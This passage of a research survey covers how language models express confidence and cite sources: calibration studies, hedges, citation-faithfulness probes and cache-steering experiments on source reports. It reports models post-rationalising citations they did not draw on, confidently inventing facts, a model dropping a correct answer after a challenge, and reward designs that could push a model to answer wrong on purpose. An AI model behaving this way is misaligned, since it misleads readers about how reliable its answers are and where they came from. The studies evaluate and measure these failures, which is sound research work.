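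The mismatch was larger on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. It put its chance of resolving each one at 61.7% on average but resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by stating 10.3% every time. Still, it tended to give higher chances to the problems it resolved, so its estimates had some value for ranking the problems.

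### Do hedges follow the model's own uncertainty?

A hedge could be informative even if it doesn't match the model's accuracy. Yona and colleagues call a hedge *faithful* if it reflects the model's internal uncertainty about that answer. "I am confident" should then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. If a model has firmly learned a misconception, stating it without a hedge would be faithful even though the answer would be wrong every time.

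Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed the same hedge to mean different levels of confidence in different models. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, a reader could learn what "perhaps" meant from that model. The researchers estimated confidence by checking how often repeated answers contradicted each other, for 13 models and 11 sets of questions, then calculated the average confidence behind each hedge. For GPT-5, these averages predicted the confidence of new answers with a typical error of 0.11 on the same kind of question and 0.26 on other kinds.

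The order of the hedges was more stable across tasks, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orders on different tasks was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. A hedge from this model suggests some uncertainty, but readers can infer little from its choice between "probably" and "possibly" that would hold on another task.

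Models that write out long reasoning still have this problem. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had another model rate how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. A small DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 0.67 on legal questions, where it got 76% right, and 0.68 on a very hard expert exam, where it got only 6% right. The larger QwQ-32B did sound less decisive on the exam than on mathematics problems (0.55 against 0.75).

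Measures of a model's internal confidence disagree, so it is harder to tell whether such wording reflects that confidence faithfully. For QwQ-32B's reasoning on the exam, a measure that uses hidden states gave 0.82 and one based only on token probabilities gave 0.61. The same words could look too cautious by the first measure and about right by the second.

### Training models to express uncertainty

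Developers can reward calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer and receives:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.20 when it states 100% confidence and 0.36, the maximum, when it states 60%. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, made calibration worse in these experiments, while RLCR improved it.

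*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a penalty for miscalibrated confidence could teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose if the penalty has no upper limit, as with a logarithmic one. When the model has a 50% chance of being right, an honest attempt would receive an average reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would receive 0. Under RLCR, the honest attempt receives an average of 0.25.

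Such training works less well if a model starts out stating nearly the same confidence every time, because it rarely tries other values and so rarely learns from them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) taught models to state low confidence on wrong answers before this training, which improved the results of all five reward methods the paper tested.

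Training can also improve ordinary hedges. Tao, Yeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sentences hedged according to how much the model's repeated answers varied in meaning. When the model wasn't asked to hedge, the AUROC of its wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA.

### Could hedges separate origins?

Even perfect calibration would not reveal an answer's origin. A half-remembered date and a shaky inference may each have a 60% chance of being right, and a calibrated model would attach "probably" to both. It would state both a famous date and a simple sum without a hedge. The RLCR reward depends only on correctness and stated confidence, so it gives no extra reward for hedging a weak memory differently from an equally weak inference.

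Hedges could still provide indirect evidence. If a calibrated model's recalled answers were right 90% of the time and its assembled ones 60%, it would hedge the assembled answers more. But the reader would have to know these rates, which vary with the type of question. For example, a model may be more reliable at adding two numbers than at remembering a minor politician's birthday.

None of the studies above labels answers as retrieved, recalled or assembled and then compares their hedges, and no other published study seems to. ConfidenceBench comes closest, because it groups its questions by what they require. Some need calculation, some need exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and some are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that strong models usually stated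 about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, the correct figure for a blind guess among four options.

A low percentage from such a model is therefore some evidence of a guess. High percentages don't distinguish calculation from recall, since a model can be sure of either. The groups also describe the questions, not the process behind each answer, and a model may guess at a question meant to test recall. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the recall questions, so many of its confident answers there may have been guesses.

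Models also confidently invent facts both with and without documents. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) tested 160 questions that each required three linked facts. Its score for confident invention was 0.594 when the model had no retrieved passages and 0.613 when it had them. Adding one correct fact to the passages raised the score to 0.656, probably because the model filled in the missing facts itself and the passages made those additions seem supported.

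A hedge may not come from the process that produced the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a finished answer so that its hedges match a separate estimate of confidence. In the rewritten answer, "probably" reflects that estimate, and the original may have contained no hedge.

### How readers respond to confident answers

Readers disagree about what hedges mean. Terranova and colleagues asked people what range of confidence a hedged answer conveyed. In English, the average range was 39% to 61%. Japanese readers assigned lower values to the most confident phrases than readers of the six other languages did. Even a perfectly consistent model would therefore give readers different impressions.

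Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people also tend to overestimate the accuracy of answers that come with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct.

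Later experiments had mixed results on the effect of explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence had risen over the course of the task. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's certainty affected people's confidence in their decisions, but explanations had no measurable effect. Among participants who saw no explanation, average confidence was 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low.

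Some of this disagreement may come from differences in what the explanations contain. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of mind by 12%. Readers can check such evidence themselves, but they have to take most of a general account of the answer on trust.

Little direct evidence shows whether people can pick out fabricated answers, but they seem poor at noticing wrong ones. In the experiment on varied explanations, participants who saw no explanation rated their confidence at 5.86 when the AI's advice was right and 5.70 when it was wrong. Across all groups, the difference was statistically reliable but very small. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that trust in RAG answers did not always match their quality, and that some readers ignored explanations when they felt they knew the topic.

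In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI answers in which human annotators had identified the false details. One version highlighted these details, another removed them, and a third made them vague, for example by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the system more when it removed the details or made them vague than when it highlighted them.

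Some of that extra trust was deserved, because the edited answers contained fewer errors. But the experiment also shows that style can mislead readers about how an answer was produced. A reader could mistake the vague version for the work of a careful writer who knew only the decade, when an editing step had removed a false date.

### Citation marks

A citation can increase trust before anyone opens it. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, report that Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found this effect even for irrelevant citations, and that trust fell sharply among people who checked a source and found it did not match. So a citation can make an invented answer look researched to anyone who does not check it.

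Sohn and colleagues tested whether a hedge makes people check an answer's source. Participants saw quiz answers with either a relevant or an unrelated source, and half the answers began with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source 70% of the time after a hedge and 30% of the time without one. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

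This was a pilot study with only six participants, and its exact percentages deserve little weight. When participants did not open an answer's source, they seem to have accepted nearly all the answers with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, even though they should have had little basis for treating the two differently. The increase in checking is more plausible, and it suggests that a hedge can usefully prompt people to check an answer even when it is a poor measure of accuracy.

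### The cost of fluency

*Honest Non-Signals* (2026) sets out the researcher Andrew Maynard's argument that a language model's fluency is real but doesn't carry the same information as a person's. A person who speaks fluently about a complex subject has usually spent time learning it, so it is reasonable to treat their fluency as evidence of knowledge. A language model produces polished prose just as easily when the content is wrong. People also tend to accept what they read unless something gives them a reason to doubt it, and fluent text gives them few reasons.

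Fluency therefore has a likelihood ratio well above 1 as evidence of knowledge when a person writes, but perhaps close to 1 when a model does. Human fluency is an imperfect sign, since students also bluff in written exams, as Kalai and colleagues note. But the argument requires only that bluffing well is harder for a person than for a model.

The same reasoning applies to doubt. *Honest Non-Signals* describes showing Claude a picture of two circles of different sizes, arranged like a well-known optical illusion in which the circles are equal. Claude correctly identified the larger one. When asked whether this wasn't the illusion, Claude apologised and changed to the wrong answer. In a person, backing down like this would suggest second thoughts about the evidence, but a model may just be producing the apology that usually follows a challenge.

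However, a person's fluency was never good evidence of where their answer came from. A lecturer who reads from notes, one who speaks from memory and one who works out the answer in advance can sound equally confident. Fluency helped listeners tell people who knew a subject from people who did not, and the argument is about why it no longer does this well for AI answers.

There is some evidence that people learn to discount fluency, which would make the argument matter less. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong AI suggestions misled 32.3% of participants with experience of AI and 40.2% of those without. When the suggestions came with written explanations, they misled 36.9% and 73.3%. But wrong suggestions with bar charts still misled experienced participants 59.0% of the time, so their caution did not extend to every format. The study also did not assign experience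 at random, and people who choose to use AI may differ in other ways.

People learn to discount a signal when they find out that it misled them. A traveller whose refund claim fails discovers that the chatbot gave a false fare rule, but not whether it misread a policy page, recalled an old rule or made one up. Experience therefore gives people little practice in judging how an answer was produced.

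## Does a citation show that the answer came from the cited source?

A citation doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited source. A model generates a mark such as "[1]" the same way it generates any other token, so the mark can point to a passage that had no effect on the answer.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim. A correct citation is also faithful if the passage was in the model's context and helped cause the model to make the claim.

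In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the context contains two documents. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and Document 2 only praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation:

| Where the model got "Berlin" | Citation | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | [1] | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | [1] | Yes | No |
| Memory | [2] | No | No |

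The citations in the last two rows are *post-rationalised*, which means the model attached them to an answer the cited passage did not produce. A reader can detect the bad citation of Document 2 by opening the document. But the first two rows give the same text, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone, as with the retrieved and recalled "Paris" in the first section.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents. Their citations can be correct but never faithful, because the model did not have the documents when it wrote. Google's Gemini app had a feature like this, which searched the web for content similar to Gemini's statements. The October 2024 version of Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* said that a link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". The current help page, *View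 related sources from Gemini Apps*, says that links may include content related to parts of the response, which doesn't mean that the response came from that content either.

Other systems put the documents in the context first and have the model write the answer and its citations together. These citations can be faithful, and most experiments test whether they are.

### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues devised a test that tries to lure a citation to the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with a smaller model and better controls. Their version has three steps:

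1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again with the same prompt, and the researchers check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about the actor, which mentions the role. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

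In the original test, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for RAG. When the second answer repeated the copied words, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

### Why the probe needs a control

An altered passage might have received a citation even without the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate in a control run:

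attributable rate = citation rate with the copied words − citation rate without them

For a relevant but uncited passage, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original context, so the model, which always chose the most probable next token, would repeat its original answer. For random passages, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate, which was only 0.2%.

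The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When a citation anywhere in the answer counted, the control rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen these passages for being cited. The Qwen model cited the altered passages in 79% to 90% of cases, so the copied words made a citation less likely. The high rate is therefore not evidence of post-rationalisation. When only a citation on the matching sentence counted, the rate attributable to the copied words was between 11% and 20%.

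Khan and Bhuyan's main results are for relevant but uncited passages. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for correct final answers. The table gives the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage:

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
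|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The original model's citations moved for about one in eight sentences on the three Wikipedia datasets. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, so a rate from one dataset does not describe a model in general.

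Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The only statistically reliable difference was for R-Search on RAGTruth, where the rate was three percentage points higher than the original model's. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points but could have missed a smaller one. The result is unsurprising, since an agent that cites the wrong passage loses no reward if its answer is right. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, and the agents' citations might differ when they run their own searches, as they were trained to do.

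### What a moved citation proves

A moved citation shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the original citation was unfaithful. In the first run, the model may well have read Ledger's name in the article it cited. In the second, it may have read the name in the same article again, then cited the passage with the closest wording. The second citation would be unfaithful, but the answer would still have been retrieved.

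The probe can also make the reverse error and miss a post-rationalised citation. A model that recalls Ledger's role from training could keep citing the article about him because the article's wording matches best, and the probe would then find nothing wrong. The share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than the 14.0% on NQ.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage may instead have been a clumsy way of following the prompt, since the model was told to use only the passages and the altered one did contain the copied words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

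Citations can also move by chance in systems that choose tokens partly at random. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved web searches by an agent based on GPT-5.4 and had the model write new answers from the same saved results. On 30 sets of identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a particular page changed between runs. To show that something other than chance moved the citations, a test on such a system has to find more movement than this.

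Selvam and Ghosh also found that layout affects citations when two pages support the same fact. They presented the same facts on one page either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received about 0.5 more citations per answer, while the competing page received about as many as before. The effect on whether the model cited the page at all was smaller and uncertain. So the number of citations to a page is a poor measure of how much the page contributed to the answer.

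Experiments on a model's hidden states also suggest that citing and answering can be partly separate. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the hidden states from one run into the other. Changing the hidden state at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The hidden state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences on the citation.

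van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document. This fits the Ledger case, where the copied words placed the actor's name in a passage about the Joker. But they studied one model, mostly with a single document at a time, and did not trace how it produced the answer. They therefore could not measure how far the two processes overlap.

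### Changing a fact in the passages

A more direct test changes the answer in the documents and looks at what the model writes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call this *counterfactual value substitution*:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false number everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
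3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false number, label the claim as retrieved. If it gives the original number, label it as recalled.

The analysis excludes cases in which the model gives neither the original number nor the altered one, and cases in which the number appears in the question. In one example, the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967. The model answered 1967 and cited two passages, so the citation was faithful even though the answer was absurd. In another, the altered passages dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model answered 1037, the date in the original passages, and cited two passages that no longer contained it.

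Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 questions each:

| Model | Claims with a clear label | Recalled | Recalled claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 94% |

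The two smallest models often left out citations altogether. The other four cited 89% to 100% of their recalled claims and 93% to 98% of their retrieved ones. The presence of a citation therefore gave almost no information about whether a claim came from the passages.

The larger Qwen models tended to rely on memory more often, probably because they have memorized more. But the Llama model's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model of similar size, so size is not the only factor. The rate also depended on the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

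### How the size of the change affects the rate

Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with smaller and larger changes to the dates:

| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the standard test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A date that is 150 years too early gives a model good reason to reject a passage it might have accepted with the correct date. The test therefore measures how strongly a model resists contradictory evidence, which is not quite the same as where its original answer came from. Abbas and colleagues think the smallest changes come closest to measuring origin, and those changes give the lowest rates.

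The test can also make a recalled answer look as if it came from the passages. A model might recall a date when the passages agree with its memory but follow the passages when they don't. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220. The test can't show whether the model had used memory for some of those 191 claims in the first run.

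### The error that doubled the rates

The first version of the test changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title, but the test labelled the claim as recalled.

Abbas and colleagues discovered this mistake when people labelled a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. The human and automatic labels disagreed on 18 of 97 claims, and the mistake caused 15 of those disagreements. Changing the titles as well reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for the Llama model. The earlier rates had looked reliable because they fell between 12% and 22% on three different datasets, but the same mistake had inflated them all.

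### The model that objected

Qwen2.5-14B often flagged the altered passages as suspect. When they dated the last season of *Jersey Shore*, an American reality show, to 2029, it gave that year with two citations but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, its answer contained the false number, the true one and an objection to the source. Llama-3.1-8B did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never.

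The model still objected in 43 cases where the date was possible and only two to five years out, so it was not just rejecting impossible dates. Abbas and colleagues count answers with such objections as retrieved, because the model asserts the number in the passage. Leaving these answers out would raise the model's recall rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

A reader can learn something about the answer's origin from an objection like this, because the passages no longer contained the true number. But the model has nothing to object to when the retrieved documents are accurate.

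These answers were hard to judge even for people who could see the altered passages. Three annotators examined 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 83% of them. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators thought the model had used memory, while the test had classified the answer as following the passages. They seem to have assumed that plainly false answers were the model's own mistakes.

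### Why checking for support does not reveal the cause

Automatic citation checks usually use an *entailment* model, a program that estimates whether a statement follows from a passage. Abbas and colleagues used one to try to distinguish recalled claims from retrieved ones. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 across the six models, which is no better than guessing. Three other entailment models did about as badly.

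Abbas and colleagues explain this by post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. This is a good explanation for ordinary use, where an accurate passage agrees with a correct answer whether or not the answer came from it.

It fits the experiment less well. The researchers had removed the original number from the passages, so the passages contradicted the recalled claims. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 recalled claims cited a passage containing the number it gave, compared with 96.5% of its cited retrieved claims. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model even gave the recalled claims higher support scores on average (0.33 against 0.21), so it evidently gave too little weight to a single wrong number.

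A better entailment model could detect these contradictions, but it would still fail in ordinary use, where there are usually none to find.

### Comparing ten methods

Entailment was one of ten methods that Abbas and colleagues compared on the same claims. Most of the others use the model's token probabilities:

| What the method examines | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities at the disputed number, with and without the passages (2 methods) | 0.79 |
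| Probabilities across the whole sentence, with and without the passages (2 methods) | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The effect of removing or isolating passages (4 methods) | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim (entailment) | 0.51 |
| Whether memory or the passages should prevail (TrustMargin) | 0.46 |

The best methods focus on the number that the test changed, because averaging over all the tokens in a sentence, perhaps a dozen, dilutes the signal. But a detector in ordinary use would not know which number to examine. Checking every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67.

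Removing passages worked less well, possibly because the model can often still get the number from another passage or from memory.

Probabilities measured only with the passages present did not help identify recalled claims, because once a passage states the answer, the model assigns the number a high probability whether or not it could produce it without the passage. It was more useful to check what the model would output without the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, 13.2% of the claims it could produce without them were recalled, compared with 2.9% of the others.

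Abbas and colleagues conclude that even their best methods mainly detect what a model has already learned, not what it used to answer. Among claims the model had already learned, the AUROC was only 0.65. A detector is most needed for these claims, because the model could have either recalled the answer or taken it from the source.

### Why most warnings would be false

The share of a detector's warnings that are correct also depends on how common recalled claims are. Suppose a system makes 1,000 cited claims and recalls 82 of them, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B. A hypothetical detector flags 70% of the recalled claims and wrongly flags 25% of the retrieved ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.8.

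| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled claims | 57 | 25 | 82 |
| Retrieved claims | 230 | 688 | 918 |
| Total | 287 | 713 | 1,000 |

Only 57 of the 287 flags, about one in five, are right. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 25% to about 6% while the detector still caught as many recalled claims.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If missing a recalled claim is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging helps only when:

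share of flags that are right > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

If only one in five flags is right, flagging is worthwhile only if missing a claim is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. That might be reasonable if a false alarm takes a reader only a minute to check. If the two errors are equally bad, half the flags have to be right. For the detector that Abbas and colleagues tested, no more than 45% were right on any of the six models.

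### Is an unfaithful citation a problem?

When Abbas and colleagues changed the numbers in the retrieved passages to false ones, between 84% and 99% of the claims they could label changed with them. For models like these, a reader who assumes that a cited claim came from the retrieved documents will usually be right. That is mainly because of how the systems work, since a citation hardly changes the odds that a claim came from the documents.

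A source that supports an answer is useful even if the model did not get the answer from it. A reader can use Document 1 to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany, wherever the model got the name. If the model recalled the fact and an independent document agrees, the reader arguably has two pieces of evidence instead of one.

Abbas and colleagues take the opposite view, that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. This seems too strong for a fact that a reliable document states plainly. Their concern is more convincing when the documents disagree. Suppose four passages date a treaty to 1912, one dates it to 1921, and the model recalls 1921 from training. It can cite the one passage that gives that date. The citation would be correct, but a reader who opened only that passage would not learn that the other four say 1912.

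### Tests on deployed assistants

Tests on commercial search assistants mostly measure whether citations are correct. Oumi, an AI startup, checked the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers when Google used Gemini 2 and 56% when it used Gemini 3, although the answers had become more accurate.

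A different analysis, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, found that only one claim in nine lacked support in its cited sources. The two results differ partly because one counts whole answers and the other counts single claims. If each claim independently had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, 56% of answers with seven claims would contain at least one unsupported claim.

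Results for *deep research* agents, which run many searches and write long reports, vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) puts their citation accuracy at 40% to 80%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports scores of 78% to 94% on one benchmark, but the best system on another scored only 65%. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) notes that a working link can lead to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim.

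Records of what an assistant retrieved can narrow down where a claim came from. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled tests of models from the same companies. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, search results that the answer never cited supported another 14% to 53% of claims. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a claim came from memory.

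At least 15% to 20% of claims were not supported by any retrieved page. These claims were less accurate on average than the supported ones. Amani and colleagues suggest that they may come from the models' memory, but a model could also have inferred or invented them.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, came closer to testing the cause by using facts that had changed after the models' training. Such changes are a natural form of value substitution, because the model's memory contains the old fact and current web pages contain the new one. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, answered that Chriss was CEO and cited PayPal's website.

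In 53.6% of its searches, Luna opened no pages and relied on the short extracts in the search results. When a model cites a page it didn't open, the citation can be faithful only to the extract, because the model never received the rest of the page. A reader can't tell from the finished answer whether the model opened the page, but can find out from the search log.

Walters and colleagues also gave seven model configurations the same saved search results. On questions that asked for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones. An answer that gives the old fact but cites a page with the new one almost certainly did not come from that page. Walters and colleagues call citations that contradict the answer "unfaithful", but by the definitions of Wallat and colleagues they are also incorrect.

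Even then, the answer may not have come from memory. The web contains old pages, and for 33 of the 47 sports facts, at least one extract in the search results still named the player's former club. For the PayPal question, the model cited an outdated article on the company's site, so it could have recalled Chriss's name or read it in the extract.

Changing the old fact in every search result would help to separate these explanations. Abbas and colleagues tested only open models because their detectors need token probabilities, which the most advanced commercial models do not provide. But comparing the answers before and after this change does not require token probabilities. Selvam and Ghosh have already had GPT-5.4 answer again after changing the layout and order of saved web pages, though they did not change the facts.

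## Can a model report where its own answer came from?

The simplest way to find out where an answer came from would be to ask the model. Its reply is a *source report*, a statement about the answer's origin, such as "I took this from the document". But a source report is also surface text, and the model generates it token by token, like the answer. Its reliability depends on what causes the model to write it.

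### Three possible causes

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" in its context, and then reports that the answer came from the document. Afendulev and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **Re-reading:** the model looks at the document again, finds "Paris" there and names the document as its source.
- **Judging:** the model compares its answer with its parametric memory. "Tokyo" conflicts with what it learned in training, so "Tokyo" must have come from the document.
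- **Trace:** answering the question left information about the source in the model's internal state, and the model uses this information later.

A model's report of where its answer came from would be tied to how it produced the answer only if the report drew on a trace of that process. If the supporting sentence is in the context, the model could re-read it and would give the same report whether it had copied "Paris" or recalled it.

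### The key-value cache

The program running a model keeps a *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to recalculate the information attention uses from earlier tokens at every step. For each token at each layer, the cache holds two lists of numbers. The *key* helps determine how much attention later tokens give to that token, and the *value* is the information they receive from it.

These numbers depend on everything that came before the token. The question "What is the capital of France?" produces different cached numbers after a sentence about France than after a sentence about snow. Researchers can therefore replace the numbers cached for a piece of text without changing the text.

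Afendulev and colleagues started with 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested four OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each fact had seven one-sentence documents with the same number of tokens, so that cache entries from one run would fit into another. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model reads a document and a question, and writes its answer.
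2. The researchers edit the cache.
3. They ask for the source of the answer, and the model replies "context" or "knowledge".

The answer is complete before the edit, so the edit can change only the report. The results were the same for all four models:

| Edit | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove a false document that the model had followed | 0% |
| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
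| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the model's answer | 0% |
| Replace the cache of the question and answer with the cache from a run that gave the same answer but the opposite report | 100% |

Re-reading alone can't explain these results, because the models' reports did not change even though the models could quote the replacement documents when asked. Judging can't explain them either. The last edit changed neither the answer nor the model's weights, so "Paris" was just as compatible with the model's memory as before.

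The results therefore favour a trace. Re-reading and judging might contribute to that trace while the model is answering, but the model doesn't need to do either afterwards to make its report.

The results were nearly as clear with Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences. Replacing the cache of the question and answer produced the expected new report in 97.2% to 100% of cases. When the researchers removed or replaced a false paragraph, the model still gave its original report in at least 98.4% of cases.

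Much of the trace is in the part of the cache that covers the question. In three of the four models, replacing only that part changed at least 75% of the reports, while replacing only the answer's part changed at most 3%. The trace doesn't necessarily form before the model settles on an answer, because the question's part includes the last position before the answer, where the model calculates the answer's first token.

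### Steering the report

Afendulev and colleagues then tried to find the part of the cache that carries the trace. In the two smaller models, they compared the values from runs with a supporting document with those from runs with an irrelevant one. The average difference gave them a direction at each layer, which they could add or subtract:

new value = old value ± strength × direction

At a strength of 3, this changed at least 98.9% of reports for every type of document, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1%. The directions also worked for new kinds of facts. For example, those from questions about capitals, continents, languages and chemical symbols changed reports about authors and inventors.

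A strength of 3 is three times the average difference between the two kinds of run. Steering this strong could force a report without revealing how the model normally produces one. At a strength of 1, steering changed between 0% and 43% of reports, depending on the model and document.

A further test avoided this problem by copying natural values instead of amplifying them. The researchers copied only the part of each key and value that lies along the directions they had found, which changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. Copying everything except this part changed only 1.1% and 0% of reports. In these runs, a small part of the cache therefore carried nearly all the information that determined the report.

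Steering along the same directions can also change the answer. The models read "The capital of France is Tokyo" and were told to follow the document. Steering towards memory while they answered switched 71% of the OLMo model's answers and 51% of the Qwen model's from the document's version to the remembered one. So the trace seems to be related to how the model selects a source, not just to how it later reports one.

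### What the trace may record

These experiments don't measure how often source reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs where the answer and the original report were both what they expected, and they worded the source question only one way.

The trace may also record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. In the main experiment, the model had instructions to use any relevant document, so it nearly always used one when it was available. A model that reported "context" whenever a relevant document was present would have given every expected report. It would also have reported "context" if it had recalled "Paris" without using the supporting sentence.

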